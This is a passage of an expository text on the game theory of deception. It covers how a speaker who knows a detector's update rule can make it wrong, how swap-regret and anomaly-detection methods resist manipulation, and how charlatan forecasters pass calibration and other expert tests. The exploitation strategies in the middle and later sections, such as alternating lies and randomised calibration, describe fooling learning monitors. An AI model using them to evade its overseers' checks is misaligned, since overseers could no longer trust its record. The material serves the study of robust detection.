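A deceiver who knows the detector's update rule can apply it to the same past rounds and work out what the detector will do next, so the deceiver doesn't have to wait for an important round.

### Predicting the next verdict

Suppose a detector learns the truth after every round and always gives the verdict that would have been right most often so far. If most past statements were honest, the speaker knows the detector will believe the next one, so the speaker lies. If most were lies, the speaker tells the truth. The detector is then wrong in every round. The same strategy works against any deterministic rule.

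If its list contains only "always honest" and "always deceptive", as in the earlier example, such a detector can make at least twice as many mistakes as the better rule. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves a similar limit for decisions of all kinds.

Randomising restores the earlier regret guarantee. With only those two rules on the list, the detector makes an average of at most 59 extra errors over 10,000 rounds, so it is right at least 49.4% of the time.

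The detector has to keep randomising. One method that Hartline describes adds a random head start to each verdict's total and chooses the verdict with the higher result. If the detector draws the head starts only once, the guarantee covers only speakers who fix all their statements in advance. Against a speaker who reacts to its verdicts, the detector needs to draw new head starts every round.

An accuracy of 49.4% is slightly worse than tossing a coin, which gives 50% without any learning. Low regret means only that the detector does not do much worse than the best rule on its list, and neither of these two rules uses any cues.

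### Detectors that only count

Many learners respond only to how often the other player has taken each action, not to the order of those actions. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, by Ahmadi and colleagues, studies opponents of this kind. It focuses mainly on empirical risk minimisation, a rule that picks the response that would have earned the most against all past actions. This rule is sensible if the other player draws every action at random from the same fixed distribution.

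To measure how much a player can gain by exploiting such a rule, they define a deception bonus. It compares two totals:

- the most the player can earn with a planned sequence of actions
- the most the player can earn by announcing fixed probabilities and sticking to them, when the opponent responds as well as possible.

Randomising alone therefore doesn't count as deception. A poker player who announced "I bluff 20% of the time" and did so would be unpredictable but not deceptive in this sense.

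In one of their games, the detector can believe a statement, doubt it or abstain. The detector gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict, and the speaker gains whatever the detector loses. Abstaining gives the detector a tiny reward and the speaker nothing, so the detector abstains when believing and doubting look equally good. In the first round, all three responses are tied, and the detector believes the statement.

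If the speaker announces a lie rate above 50%, the detector can profit by doubting everything. If the rate is below 50%, it can profit by believing everything. At exactly 50%, the detector abstains, so the best announced strategy earns the speaker nothing. But a speaker who alternates between lying and telling the truth does much better.

| Round | Speaker | Detector | Speaker's points |
|---|---|---|---|
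| 1 | Lies | Believes | 1 |
| 2 | Tells the truth | Doubts | 1 |
| 3 | Lies | Abstains | 0 |
| 4 | Tells the truth | Doubts | 1 |
| 5 | Lies | Abstains | 0 |

After each lie, the detector has counted one more lie than truth, so it doubts the next statement, which is true. That evens the count, and the detector abstains. The last two rows then repeat forever. Over 10,000 rounds, the speaker earns 5,001 points and the detector never gives a correct verdict.

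Most of these points come from truths that the detector doubts, but a speaker who would rather have lies believed can start with a truth instead. The speaker gives up a point in the first round. After that, the detector believes every lie and abstains on every truth, and the speaker finishes with 4,999 points.

The detector can't spot a simple alternation between lies and truths because it keeps only totals, and 5,000 of each give the same totals whether they alternate or come at random. Like the coarse reasoners in the Paris experiment, it tracks how often the speaker lies but not when.

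### How hard is it to plan the deception?

The best sequence is easy to find when the speaker can only tell the truth or lie. Since the detector's response depends only on the number of truths and lies so far, the speaker can calculate the best way to reach each pair of counts, starting with the smallest counts. For 10,000 rounds there are about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

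With more actions, the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence against empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard, so no method can always do it quickly unless a large family of problems that seem intractable can also be solved quickly. It is also NP-hard to get within a constant factor of the best payoff, or within Tᵅ points of it over T rounds for any fixed α between 0 and 1. This is true even when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

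Some deceptions also take many rounds to succeed. In one of their games, the deceiver has five actions and profits only if the opponent makes one particular mistake. The opponent makes it only when several totals cancel out exactly, which takes at least 12,901 rounds.

These results offer a detector little reassurance, because they describe the hardest games and a deceiver can do harm without the best possible plan. In the believe, doubt or abstain game, for example, a deceiver can do harm simply by alternating.

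Keeping the update rule secret may not help the detector much either. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a deceiver who knows only that the opponent uses one of several count-based rules, each with a short memory. The deceiver works out a good sequence of actions against each rule, tries them all and increasingly repeats those that work. This gets the deceiver about half the reward it could have got by knowing the rule, minus a loss that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The method requires a neutral action that the deceiver can repeat to clear the opponent's memory.

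The size of the bonus depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, 500 for each setting, and calculated the bonus against empirical risk minimisation. When one player's gain was the other's loss, the bonus was substantial and grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It was consistently small when the players' payoffs were unrelated, perhaps because such games often contain outcomes that suit both.

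### No regret, and still exploited

A randomised detector with low regret is safe in the believe, doubt or abstain game. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a speaker can't gain a lasting advantage over such a learner if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number. The same is true if the learner has only two responses, so a detector that can only answer "honest" or "deceptive" is also safe. But low regret doesn't guarantee safety when the detector has three responses and the two sides' interests only partly conflict.

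The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a speaker can earn per round by announcing fixed probabilities in advance. It is also the second of the two totals in the deception bonus. To see how a speaker can beat it, suppose an insurance clerk can pay a claim in full, pay half or investigate, with these made-up payoffs. Honest claims earn the claimant nothing beyond what the insurer owes.

| Clerk's response | Clerk's points, honest claim | Clerk's points, false claim | Claimant's gain from a false claim |
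|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| Pay half | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Investigate | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The clerk does best to pay in full if fewer than a third of claims are false, to pay half if between a third and two thirds are false, and to investigate if more than two thirds are false. A claimant who announces that a third of claims will be false gains 6 from each false claim, or 2 per claim on average. A claimant who announces two thirds gains 3 from each false claim, which also averages 2 per claim. No other rate does better, so the Stackelberg value is 2.

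Now suppose the clerk learns by choosing whichever response has the best total so far, and the claimant makes 1,000 honest claims followed by 2,000 false ones.

| Claims | Type | Clerk's response | Claimant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Honest | Pay in full | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,500 | False | Pay in full | 3,000 |
| 1,501 to 3,000 | False | Pay half | 4,500 |

The honest claims leave full payment with a total of 1,000 points and investigation with minus 2,000. It takes 500 false claims to use up full payment's points, and investigation is so far behind that it doesn't catch up until the very end. The claimant gains 7,500, or 2.5 per claim, compared with the 6,000 that the best announced strategy would have gained.

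The clerk nevertheless has no regret, because the clerk's total is 0 and the best fixed responses, paying half every time or investigating every time, would also have scored 0.

Deng and colleagues prove that this kind of plan works against every "mean-based" learner, meaning one that nearly always picks a response with one of the best totals so far. Many standard randomised methods are mean-based, including those that shrink the weights of unsuccessful rules. In their example, the Stackelberg value is 0, but a player who takes one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half earns about 1 point per round.

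### Swap regret

Sorting the rounds by response reveals the clerk's mistake. All 1,500 claims that the clerk half paid were false, and investigating them instead would have earned 1,500 points. Swap regret measures this kind of missed opportunity. For each response, it finds how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single replacement in every round where the learner chose that response. It then adds up these amounts. The clerk's ordinary regret is 0, but the swap regret is 1,500, or half a point per claim when averaged over all claims.

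A learner has no swap regret if this average shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other player does. Deng and colleagues prove that no speaker facing such a learner can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. In the insurance example, full payment must be close to the best response to the claims that receive it, so at most about a third of those claims can be false, and the claimant gains at most about 2 from each on average. At most about two thirds of half-paid claims can be false, which again limits the average gain to about 2. The claimant gains nothing from investigated claims. The claimant's long-run average therefore can't exceed 2, whatever order the claims arrive in.

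A clerk can achieve this with a technique from the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which turns any ordinary low-regret method into one with low swap regret. The clerk runs a separate copy of the method for each response, and each copy learns from the rounds in which its response was used. When the clerk switches to half payment, the copy for that response starts with fresh records. Those records contain only false claims, so investigation soon looks better, however many honest claims came before.

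Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary. If a learner's swap regret doesn't shrink in this way, then in some game the other player can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value. If the learner's total swap regret on some sequence is R, there is a game in which the other player earns at least R/2 more.

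The claimant can still lie. Deng and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a speaker can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any learner with low regret by using the same probabilities in every round. In the insurance example, the clerk with no swap regret still pays a false claim in full about one time in three if the claimant chooses that rate. But the claimant can't gain anything extra by manipulating how the clerk learns.

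Ruling out manipulation isn't always best for the learner, either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study a learner who doesn't know what the other player wants. They prove that no-swap-regret methods are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. Many popular low-regret methods are not Pareto-optimal in some games, but no-swap-regret methods aren't the only ones that are. The paper also cites work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner can be manipulated.

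### Slow protection and private information

Protection against manipulation can take a very long time to develop. Suppose a choice hardly matters to the detector but matters a lot to the deceiver, such as whether to ask for one more document. If the wrong choice lowers the detector's payoff by 0.01 points and raises the deceiver's by 1, a detector with an average swap regret of only 0.005 can choose wrongly half the time. The deceiver then gains an average of 0.5 points per round, even though the Stackelberg value may be 0. Hartline gives an example in which the deceiver's extra gain can be any multiple of the detector's swap regret.

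For k responses, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives a limit on average swap regret of

2√(k ln k / n)

With three responses, this doesn't fall to 0.005 until about 527,000 rounds have passed.

These results also don't cover Bayesian games, in which at least one player has private information. Mansour and colleagues study Bayesian games where the learner privately sees some information before each response. For example, the clerk might see a risk score from 1 to 10 for each claim, while the claimant knows only how common each score is. The researchers show that the claimant can still beat the Stackelberg value even if the clerk runs a separate no-swap-regret method for each score.

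They prove that a stronger condition is sufficient. Roughly, it treats a plan, which assigns one response to every score, as a single choice and considers replacing whole plans with other plans. With three responses and ten scores, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. Ignoring constants, the regret of their method after T rounds is at most √(TV ln V), where V is the number of plans. This limit falls below an average of one point per round only after about 650,000 rounds. They suspect that no method can avoid this rapid growth with the number of scores.

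In lie detection, the speaker usually has private information, so these results cover only part of the problem. Hartline notes that games with several moves per round also require more than low swap regret.

### A deceiver the prior leaves out

A Bayesian detector can avoid the weakness of simple counting by considering patterns in time, such as alternation or a long period of honesty before a betrayal. But it can learn only patterns to which it gives some weight at the start, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero. The earlier bound on its total forecasting error, ln(1/w), grows slowly as the true pattern's starting weight w shrinks, but becomes infinite when w is zero.

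Suppose a speaker tells the truth 100 times and then lies. One detector assumes that every speaker lies at some fixed rate and that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After 100 truths, it puts the chance of a lie in the next round at 1/102, or about 1%. A second detector gives that assumption a 99% weight and gives the other 1% to the pattern "honest for 100 rounds, then a lie". A speaker who follows this pattern is certain to tell 100 truths first, while a speaker with an unknown fixed rate does so with a probability of 1/101. After 100 truths, the second detector's weight on the pattern therefore rises from 1% to about 50%, and it puts the chance of a lie in the next round at 51%.

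The second detector's success also depends on the weight it gives to other patterns. If it had also given a 50% weight to speakers who never lie, it would have put the chance of a lie at only 2%, because a patient deceiver and an honest speaker would both have told 100 truths. It would also need to guess when the lie will come. Spreading the 1% weight over 1,000 possible rounds leaves 0.001% for each, but this raises ln(1/w) only from 4.6 to 11.5. The detector can therefore include many patterns without raising ln(1/w) much, but the deceiver's pattern has to be among them.

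The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a general result of this kind in 1993. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the other players' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict one another. But the other player's strategy depends on that player's own beliefs and plans, so it is hard to be sure that a list of patterns includes it.

### When both sides try to predict

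*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) proves that in some games no learning method can overcome this difficulty. Its example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A detector and a deceiver are in much the same position, since the detector wants to believe truths and doubt lies, while the deceiver wants the opposite.

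If both players know all the payoffs, each can correctly predict that the other will choose at random, with known probabilities. Foster and Young add a little uncertainty by changing the prizes. One player might buy the other an ice cream cone or a milk shake, depending on how the coins land, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round:

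1. Suppose both players choose with certainty and both forecasts are roughly right. The deceiver can then see what the detector will do and chooses a mismatch, while the detector can see what the deceiver will do and chooses a match. Both can't succeed, so at least one player must be choosing at random.
2. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are exactly equally good. If a deceiver is indifferent when the chance of being believed is 51.8%, and forecasts a chance of 52%, the deceiver will lie for certain.
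3. After ten rounds there are only about a million possible histories (4¹⁰), so there are only about a million forecasts that the deceiver could have reached. The deceiver's exact point of indifference could be any number in a range. The chance that it equals one of those forecasts is zero.

So in every round, at least one of the players makes a bad prediction. Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future, which is much harder because patient players can follow complicated plans. They prove that if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. This holds whatever the players believe at first and however they learn from each other's actions. Learning to predict here means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The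 abstract of the journal version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describes forecasts that are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their result requires a grain of truth, which is missing here. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each player's best response is then almost always to play heads for certain or tails for certain, and it changes as the evidence changes. So neither player behaves in a way the other considers possible. The economist John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find plausible beliefs that avoid the problem.

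The theorem doesn't establish which player fails, so the detector might predict well while the deceiver doesn't. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. Real people sometimes choose at random even when one option is slightly better, and so does a detector that uses a randomised low-regret method. Such a detector can keep its errors close to those of the best fixed rule without ever predicting the deceiver. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may see regular behaviour. With some simple learning rules, the overall share of heads settles at the equilibrium level even though the players never learn to predict each round.

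### Certain and wrong

Bayesians often defend their method with a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1953. Under this theorem, as evidence accumulates, a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis moves to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except in cases that have a total probability of zero. But the Bayesian's own prior determines which cases have zero probability, and a deceiver may behave in exactly the way the prior rules out.

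Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) examine those exceptional cases in *Deceptive Credences*. The worst are "deceptive" ones, in which the Bayesian becomes certain of something false. They show that these cases exist whenever a Bayesian starts out certain of a hypothesis that could be false and gives every finite run of evidence a prior probability above zero. Every run of evidence then leaves the hypothesis at 100%.

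For example, a detector that assumes a fixed lie rate is certain from the start that the share of lies will eventually settle. Suppose a speaker tells 10 truths, 100 lies, 1,000 truths, 10,000 lies and so on. The overall share of lies swings between about 9% and 91% forever, yet the detector remains certain that it will settle.

The same speaker can also mislead the detector about a question on which it starts with an open mind, such as whether the speaker's long-run lie rate is below 50%. The detector becomes almost certain that it is after each long run of truths, then almost certain that it isn't after each long run of lies. Gong and colleagues call such cases "intermittently deceptive" and consider them less serious than permanent certainty about something false. But someone who decides whether to sign a contract while the detector is wrong may be misled just as badly.

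False certainty doesn't always lead to poor verdicts. If this detector bases its verdicts on the overall share of lies so far, it will be right about 90% of the time, because each run is much longer than all the previous runs combined. False certainty does harm when someone relies on the hypothesis itself, for example by assuming that a speaker who has been honest lately will stay honest.

Gong and colleagues argue that a detector can't protect itself just by admitting from the start that it could be deceived. They consider an unusual type of probability, in which the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities don't have to add up to the probability that one of them is true. With it, a Bayesian can give a positive probability to ending up certain of something false. But in the cases they examine, the Bayesian becomes certain anyway and can't tell whether its certainty is about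 a truth or a falsehood, so its initial doubt has no effect on later decisions.

### Watching for surprises

A detector can still notice that its predictions are failing, even if the true explanation isn't one it has considered. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) builds a learner around this idea. The paper studies players who reason about each other to different depths. The simplest just react to what happens. A player one level up assumes that everyone else just reacts, and a player above that takes into account what the second player believes. A player can't represent anyone who reasons more deeply than itself, so a deeper reasoner can plan actions to create a false belief that the shallower one can't recognise as a trick.

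Their system, called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), adds two parts to an ordinary Bayesian learner. The first compares the other player's behaviour with what the learner's beliefs predict. If the two differ too much, the learner concludes that its beliefs don't account for that player. It then switches to the second part, a defensive strategy that doesn't rely on those beliefs. For example, the learner might reject a deal even though its beliefs predict a profit. The threat of this response makes manipulation less rewarding.

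Alon and colleagues tested the system in two games. In a repeated ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the other game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only one of them knows which of two sets of payoffs applies. The uninformed player has to infer this from the informed player's actions, which may be misleading. In both games, the system led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by players who reasoned more deeply.

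A check of this kind would have helped the counting detector, which assumes that the speaker's statements are independent and that about half are lies. Under that assumption, ten statements that strictly alternate between truth and lies have a probability of about 1 in 500, so the check could have revealed a problem within ten rounds. The clerk who received 1,000 honest claims and then a run of false ones could have noticed even sooner.

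The check can produce false alarms, because unusual behaviour isn't always deceptive. A test that reacts to any behaviour with a probability below 1 in 500 will flag about 20 of every 10,000 speakers who behave as the detector expects. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive version of the same mechanism could help explain suspicious and conspiratorial thinking in people.

A deceiver who knows about the check can also try to stay just below its threshold. Alon and colleagues accept this but point out that doing so restricts the deceiver, since behaviour that resembles what the detector expects is less profitable. The check also gives no warning of a first betrayal by a patient deceiver, whose record until then looks honest.

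## Can a long track record expose someone who only pretends to know?

A weather forecaster can deceive people by pretending to know something about the weather. Suppose the forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning, and a tester sees every evening whether it rained. The tester wants to tell a true expert, who knows the real probabilities, from a charlatan, who knows nothing and only wants to pass the test. This ought to be easy, because the tester learns every outcome, regardless of how they have judged the forecaster so far, and can keep collecting outcomes for years.

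### Calibration

One forecast of a 70% chance of rain proves little, since it is compatible with both rain and sunshine. But if the forecaster knows the real probabilities, it should rain on about 70% of the days with that forecast, on about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on. A forecaster whose numbers match in this way is called calibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a true expert becomes calibrated in the long run, so a tester who rejects uncalibrated forecasters won't reject true experts.

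A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of wet days among all days with that forecast. Both forecasters have a perfect score of 0, though the second says nothing useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It equals the calibration score plus a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

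Foster and Hart recommend using the Brier score to identify expertise. But with only one forecaster, the tester doesn't know what a good score would be. If the chance of rain is 50% every day, even a true expert scores 0.25, the same as someone who always forecasts 50%.

### Passing without knowing anything

The easiest test to cheat compares the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe how a charlatan can pass it by forecasting 100% if it has rained more often so far than the forecasts implied, 0% if it has rained less often, and 50% if the two agree. The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day.

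Calibration is harder to fake because the tester checks each forecast separately. A charlatan who follows a predictable rule can fail badly, since it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Yet Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a charlatan who randomises can become calibrated whatever the weather. This holds even if the weather depends on everything up to yesterday, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random draw.

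Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version in which the charlatan says only "25%" or "75%". To pass, it must rain on no more than about half of the 25% days and on at least about half of the 75% days. The charlatan keeps two totals:

- E is the number of wet days among the 25% days, minus half the number of 25% days.
- D is half the number of 75% days, minus the number of wet days among them.

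A positive total means the corresponding forecast is doing badly. If D isn't positive, the charlatan says 75%. If D is positive but E isn't, the charlatan says 25%. If both are positive, the charlatan says 25% with probability D/(D + E) and 75% otherwise.

Suppose E is 3 and D is 1, so the charlatan says 25% with a probability of one quarter. If it rains, there is a one in four chance that E rises by ½ and a three in four chance that D falls by ½. Weighted by the sizes of the two totals, these changes cancel out:

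3 × ½ × ¼ = 1 × ½ × ¾

If it stays dry, both changes reverse and still cancel, so the sum of the squares of the positive totals grows by at most ¼ a day on average. After 10,000 days its expected value is at most 2,500, which corresponds to a total of about 50. If the forecast was 25% on 5,000 of those days, a total of 50 would mean it rained on 51% of those 5,000, barely above the limit. The error keeps shrinking as a share of all days, and a similar method works for forecasts as precise as the tester likes.

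### Why better tests fail too

Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test always gives a verdict in finite time, and a true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the real probabilities are. Then a charlatan who knows the test can pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as they like, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

For example, suppose the forecaster must state in advance the probability of each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten wet or dry days. The tester lists the sequences with the lowest stated probabilities, including as many as possible without their total exceeding 5%. The forecaster fails if the actual sequence is on the list, so a true expert fails at most 5% of the time. A charlatan can announce nearly equal probabilities for all the sequences, with tiny differences chosen at random. The list then contains 51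 sequences, and every sequence is equally likely to be on it. The charlatan therefore has only a 51 in 1,024 chance of failing, or about 5%, whatever the weather.

The general proof treats the test as a game between the charlatan and an opponent who chooses the probabilities of the weather.

1. If the charlatan knew the opponent's choice, announcing it would be enough to pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because the test is safe for true experts.
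2. This remains true if the opponent picks at random from several sets of probabilities, since the mixture is itself a set of probabilities that the charlatan could announce.
3. The minimax theorem says that if a player could secure some result by knowing the opponent's random strategy, the player also has a single random strategy that secures almost the same result without knowing it.

Rock-paper-scissors works in the same way. A player who knew the opponent's probabilities could always at least break even on average, but so can a player who knows nothing, by choosing each option at random a third of the time. The theorem needs certain technical conditions, which are met if verdicts come in finite time.

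A charlatan can pass any test that uses only each day's forecast and its outcome, even one with no time limit, if the test rarely rejects true experts. Olszewski and Sandroni prove this in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*.

Keeping the test secret helps the tester a little. Suppose the tester secretly picks one ten-day sequence and rejects a theory only if that sequence occurs and the theory gave it less than a 5% chance. No theory can give at least a 5% chance to more than 20 sequences, so a charlatan can't prepare for all 1,024. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) uses a two-day version of this example to show that a charlatan can't be ready for every test at once. But a charlatan who knows the probabilities with which the tester chooses a test is as safe as before. In the example, a tester who picks a sequence at random will hardly ever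 pick the one that occurs.

The minimax argument also proves that a suitable strategy exists without showing that anyone can calculate it. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to cheat.

### Asking for the whole theory

A tester can demand more than daily forecasts by asking for a complete theory, which gives the chance of rain after every possible history, including histories that never occur. It might include the forecast "if it rains tomorrow, there is an 80% chance of rain the day after", which the tester can use even if tomorrow is dry. In 2006, Dekel and Feinberg showed that there are tests of complete theories that no random strategy can pass on every sequence.

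Pomatto explains the idea with white and black swans, but wet and dry days work too. For each theory, the tester finds a number n such that the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n days are all wet and a later day is dry. The tester rejects the theory if and only if this happens. For a theory that treats rain as a coin toss, n is 5. For one that gives rain a 90% chance every day, n is 29.

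A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. But a charlatan who chooses between these two theories at random is certain to fail if it rains for 29 days and then stops. Whatever method of randomising the charlatan uses, a long enough wet spell will defeat nearly every theory they might have drawn. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because this tester can reject a theory in finite time but may never be able to pass one, since it can't reach a verdict while the rain continues.

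This tester can take a long time to expose a charlatan. If a charlatan announces a 99.99% chance of rain every day, the tester can't reject that theory for 29,956 days, or about 82 years. Another test would reject it much sooner, but *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* proves that, for any test that is unlikely to reject a true expert and any number of days, a charlatan can probably avoid rejection for that long.

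The weather needed to expose a charlatan may also be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a more powerful test on the same principle, but they don't claim that a charlatan will probably fail it. Given any finite list of ways the weather might work, a charlatan can choose theories that are likely to pass under every one on the list.

### Ruling out some theories

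The second step of the minimax proof does not hold if the charlatan is not allowed to announce a mixture. Suppose the tester knows that the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day, and accepts only those two theories. After 11 days, the tester passes the theory that fits the majority of days. A true expert fails about three times in 10,000. A charlatan has to guess, and the guess is wrong at least half the time under one or both of the theories.

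The tester can also permit a much wider range of theories and exclude only those whose forecasts stay close to 50%. To pass, a theory must make the actual weather at least 20 times as probable as coin tossing would. A true expert with a permitted theory will almost certainly manage this, given enough days. But if the weather were a series of coin tosses, no theory could have more than a 5% chance of passing. Otherwise, the probabilities the theory gives to the sequences on which it passes would add up to more than 100%. So whatever random strategy the charlatan uses, there is at least one sequence on which the charlatan passes no more than 5% of the time.

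The drawback is that the tester dismisses anyone who correctly says that rain is a toss-up. Some restrictions also fail. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a charlatan can still delay rejection if the tester permits only theories in which the order of wet and dry days makes no difference, because mixtures of such theories have the same property.

In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) limit experts to theories whose details an observer could learn from data. Their test requires the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A true expert can pass, but a charlatan can't be sure of passing. No such test exists if the expert may announce any theory.

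### Checking experts against each other

With a second forecaster, the tester can compare forecasts. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) consider two experts who each give a probability that unemployment will rise. In the periods when one says 40% and the other says 30%, at most one of them can match how often unemployment actually rises. Their cross-calibration test therefore compares each expert's forecasts with the actual frequency separately for every combination of forecasts. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, and a charlatan tested alongside one passes only by making nearly the same forecasts in all but a finite number of periods.

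Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, identify the informed expert by checking whose forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. Their test reaches any desired precision within a fixed time, but that time can be long. If the true chance of an event is 40% every month and the charlatan always says 30%, it typically takes about 133 months, or 11 years, before the informed expert's forecasts have given the outcomes 20 times the probability that the charlatan's have.

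Comparing a charlatan with a true expert works where testing the charlatan alone fails, because the expert knows more than a mixture of the possibilities. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 90% every day or 10% every day. A charlatan tested alone can announce the mixture of those two possibilities and be right about everything an outsider could know. A rival who knows how the coin landed will soon forecast better.

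Feinberg and Stewart have all the experts announce their forecasts at the same time, which matters because a charlatan who sees a rival's forecast first can exploit it. If it has rained on 60% of the days when the rival said 80%, the charlatan says 60% whenever the rival says 80%. Foster and Hart prove that this method gives the charlatan a long-run Brier score at least as good as the rival's.

If nobody in the group is a true expert, comparing forecasters may not expose any of the charlatans. For any comparative test that rarely rejects the truth, several charlatans can each randomize their choice of theory, without coordinating, so that all are likely to pass whatever happens. Feinberg and Stewart point out that once the others' strategies are fixed, each charlatan in effect faces a test for a single forecaster.

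They avoid this by making their own test, which sorts forecasts into ranges, slightly stricter, so that neighbouring ranges can't share a boundary. Two charlatans who randomise independently can then both pass only on a "small" set of sequences. The stricter test also fails some true experts, such as one whose correct forecasts rise towards a boundary without ever reaching it. "Small" is a technical term here and has little to do with probability. The sequences on which a true expert is calibrated also form a small set, yet the actual weather is certain to be one of them.

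### A tester with a prior

A tester with a Bayesian prior can also act as the second forecaster, making and updating forecasts and comparing them with the expert's. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that such a test can separate true experts from charlatans with high probability under the tester's own prior.

But this test rejects true experts when the tester would quickly have learned the right probabilities without them. For example, if the tester starts with a 10% weight on "a 70% chance of rain every day", that theory can never make the weather more than ten times as probable as the tester's own forecasts do. An expert who correctly announces it therefore can't outpredict the tester by enough to pass. This may be a tolerable mistake, since the tester had little to learn from that expert. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, construct a test based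 on calibration that also stops charlatans but fails some true experts.

### Paying experts who can find out more

In all these tests, the expert knows the probabilities from the start. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who can learn more. They ask whether a client can offer a contract that every expert would accept and a charlatan would refuse. If experts can't learn anything new, no such contract exists, because a charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept, whatever the charlatan believes.

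Suppose a new treatment has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success. An expert can run a pilot study that costs 5 and points to the right figure 75% of the time. The client offers a contract that pays 46 to anyone who accepts it. That person names the outcome they think is less likely, success or failure, and pays a penalty of 100 if it happens.

| Person offered the contract | Expected penalty | Cost of study | Expected profit |
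|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks both figures equally likely | 37.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Charlatan who thinks both figures equally likely | 50 | – | −4 |
| Charlatan who is 60% sure of one figure | 45 | – | 1 |

Every expert can at least break even by accepting the contract, but the undecided charlatan does better to refuse it. The expert and this charlatan start with the same belief and differ only in their ability to learn. As the last row shows, the contract deters only charlatans who put the chance of success between 46% and 54%. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans under all beliefs, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert could reach.

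The client also needs to know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost, and to be able to set a large enough penalty. The charlatan may be able to learn something too, as long as the expert can learn sufficiently more.

### From false experts to ordinary lies

Charlatans pass these tests for much the same reason that a learning detector can limit its regret. Randomising protects the detector's verdicts from a speaker who tries to make them wrong, and the charlatan's forecasts from weather that would make them wrong. So a good record on a known test is weak evidence of knowledge if a speaker could have produced it by adjusting to past results. This applies to anyone who makes hedged claims, such as a financial adviser who gives only probabilities.

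Most liars state their claims as certain, so a single fact can expose them. If someone reports a bicycle stolen, finding it in their garage settles the matter. A tester could likewise make forecasters say whether or not it will rain. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, a charlatan would be right ten days in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But because this test leaves no room for honest doubt, even a true expert who knows that the chance of rain is 70% every day would pass only about 3% of the time.

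The impossibility results apply to a tester who will hardly ever reject a true expert, makes no assumptions about how the world works and sees only forecasts and outcomes. They therefore don't mean that lie detectors can't learn from feedback. An insurance clerk can tolerate some false accusations, and can use receipts and police reports as well as the claimant's record. Selective feedback is a separate problem for the clerk, since the impossibility results hold even when the tester sees every outcome.

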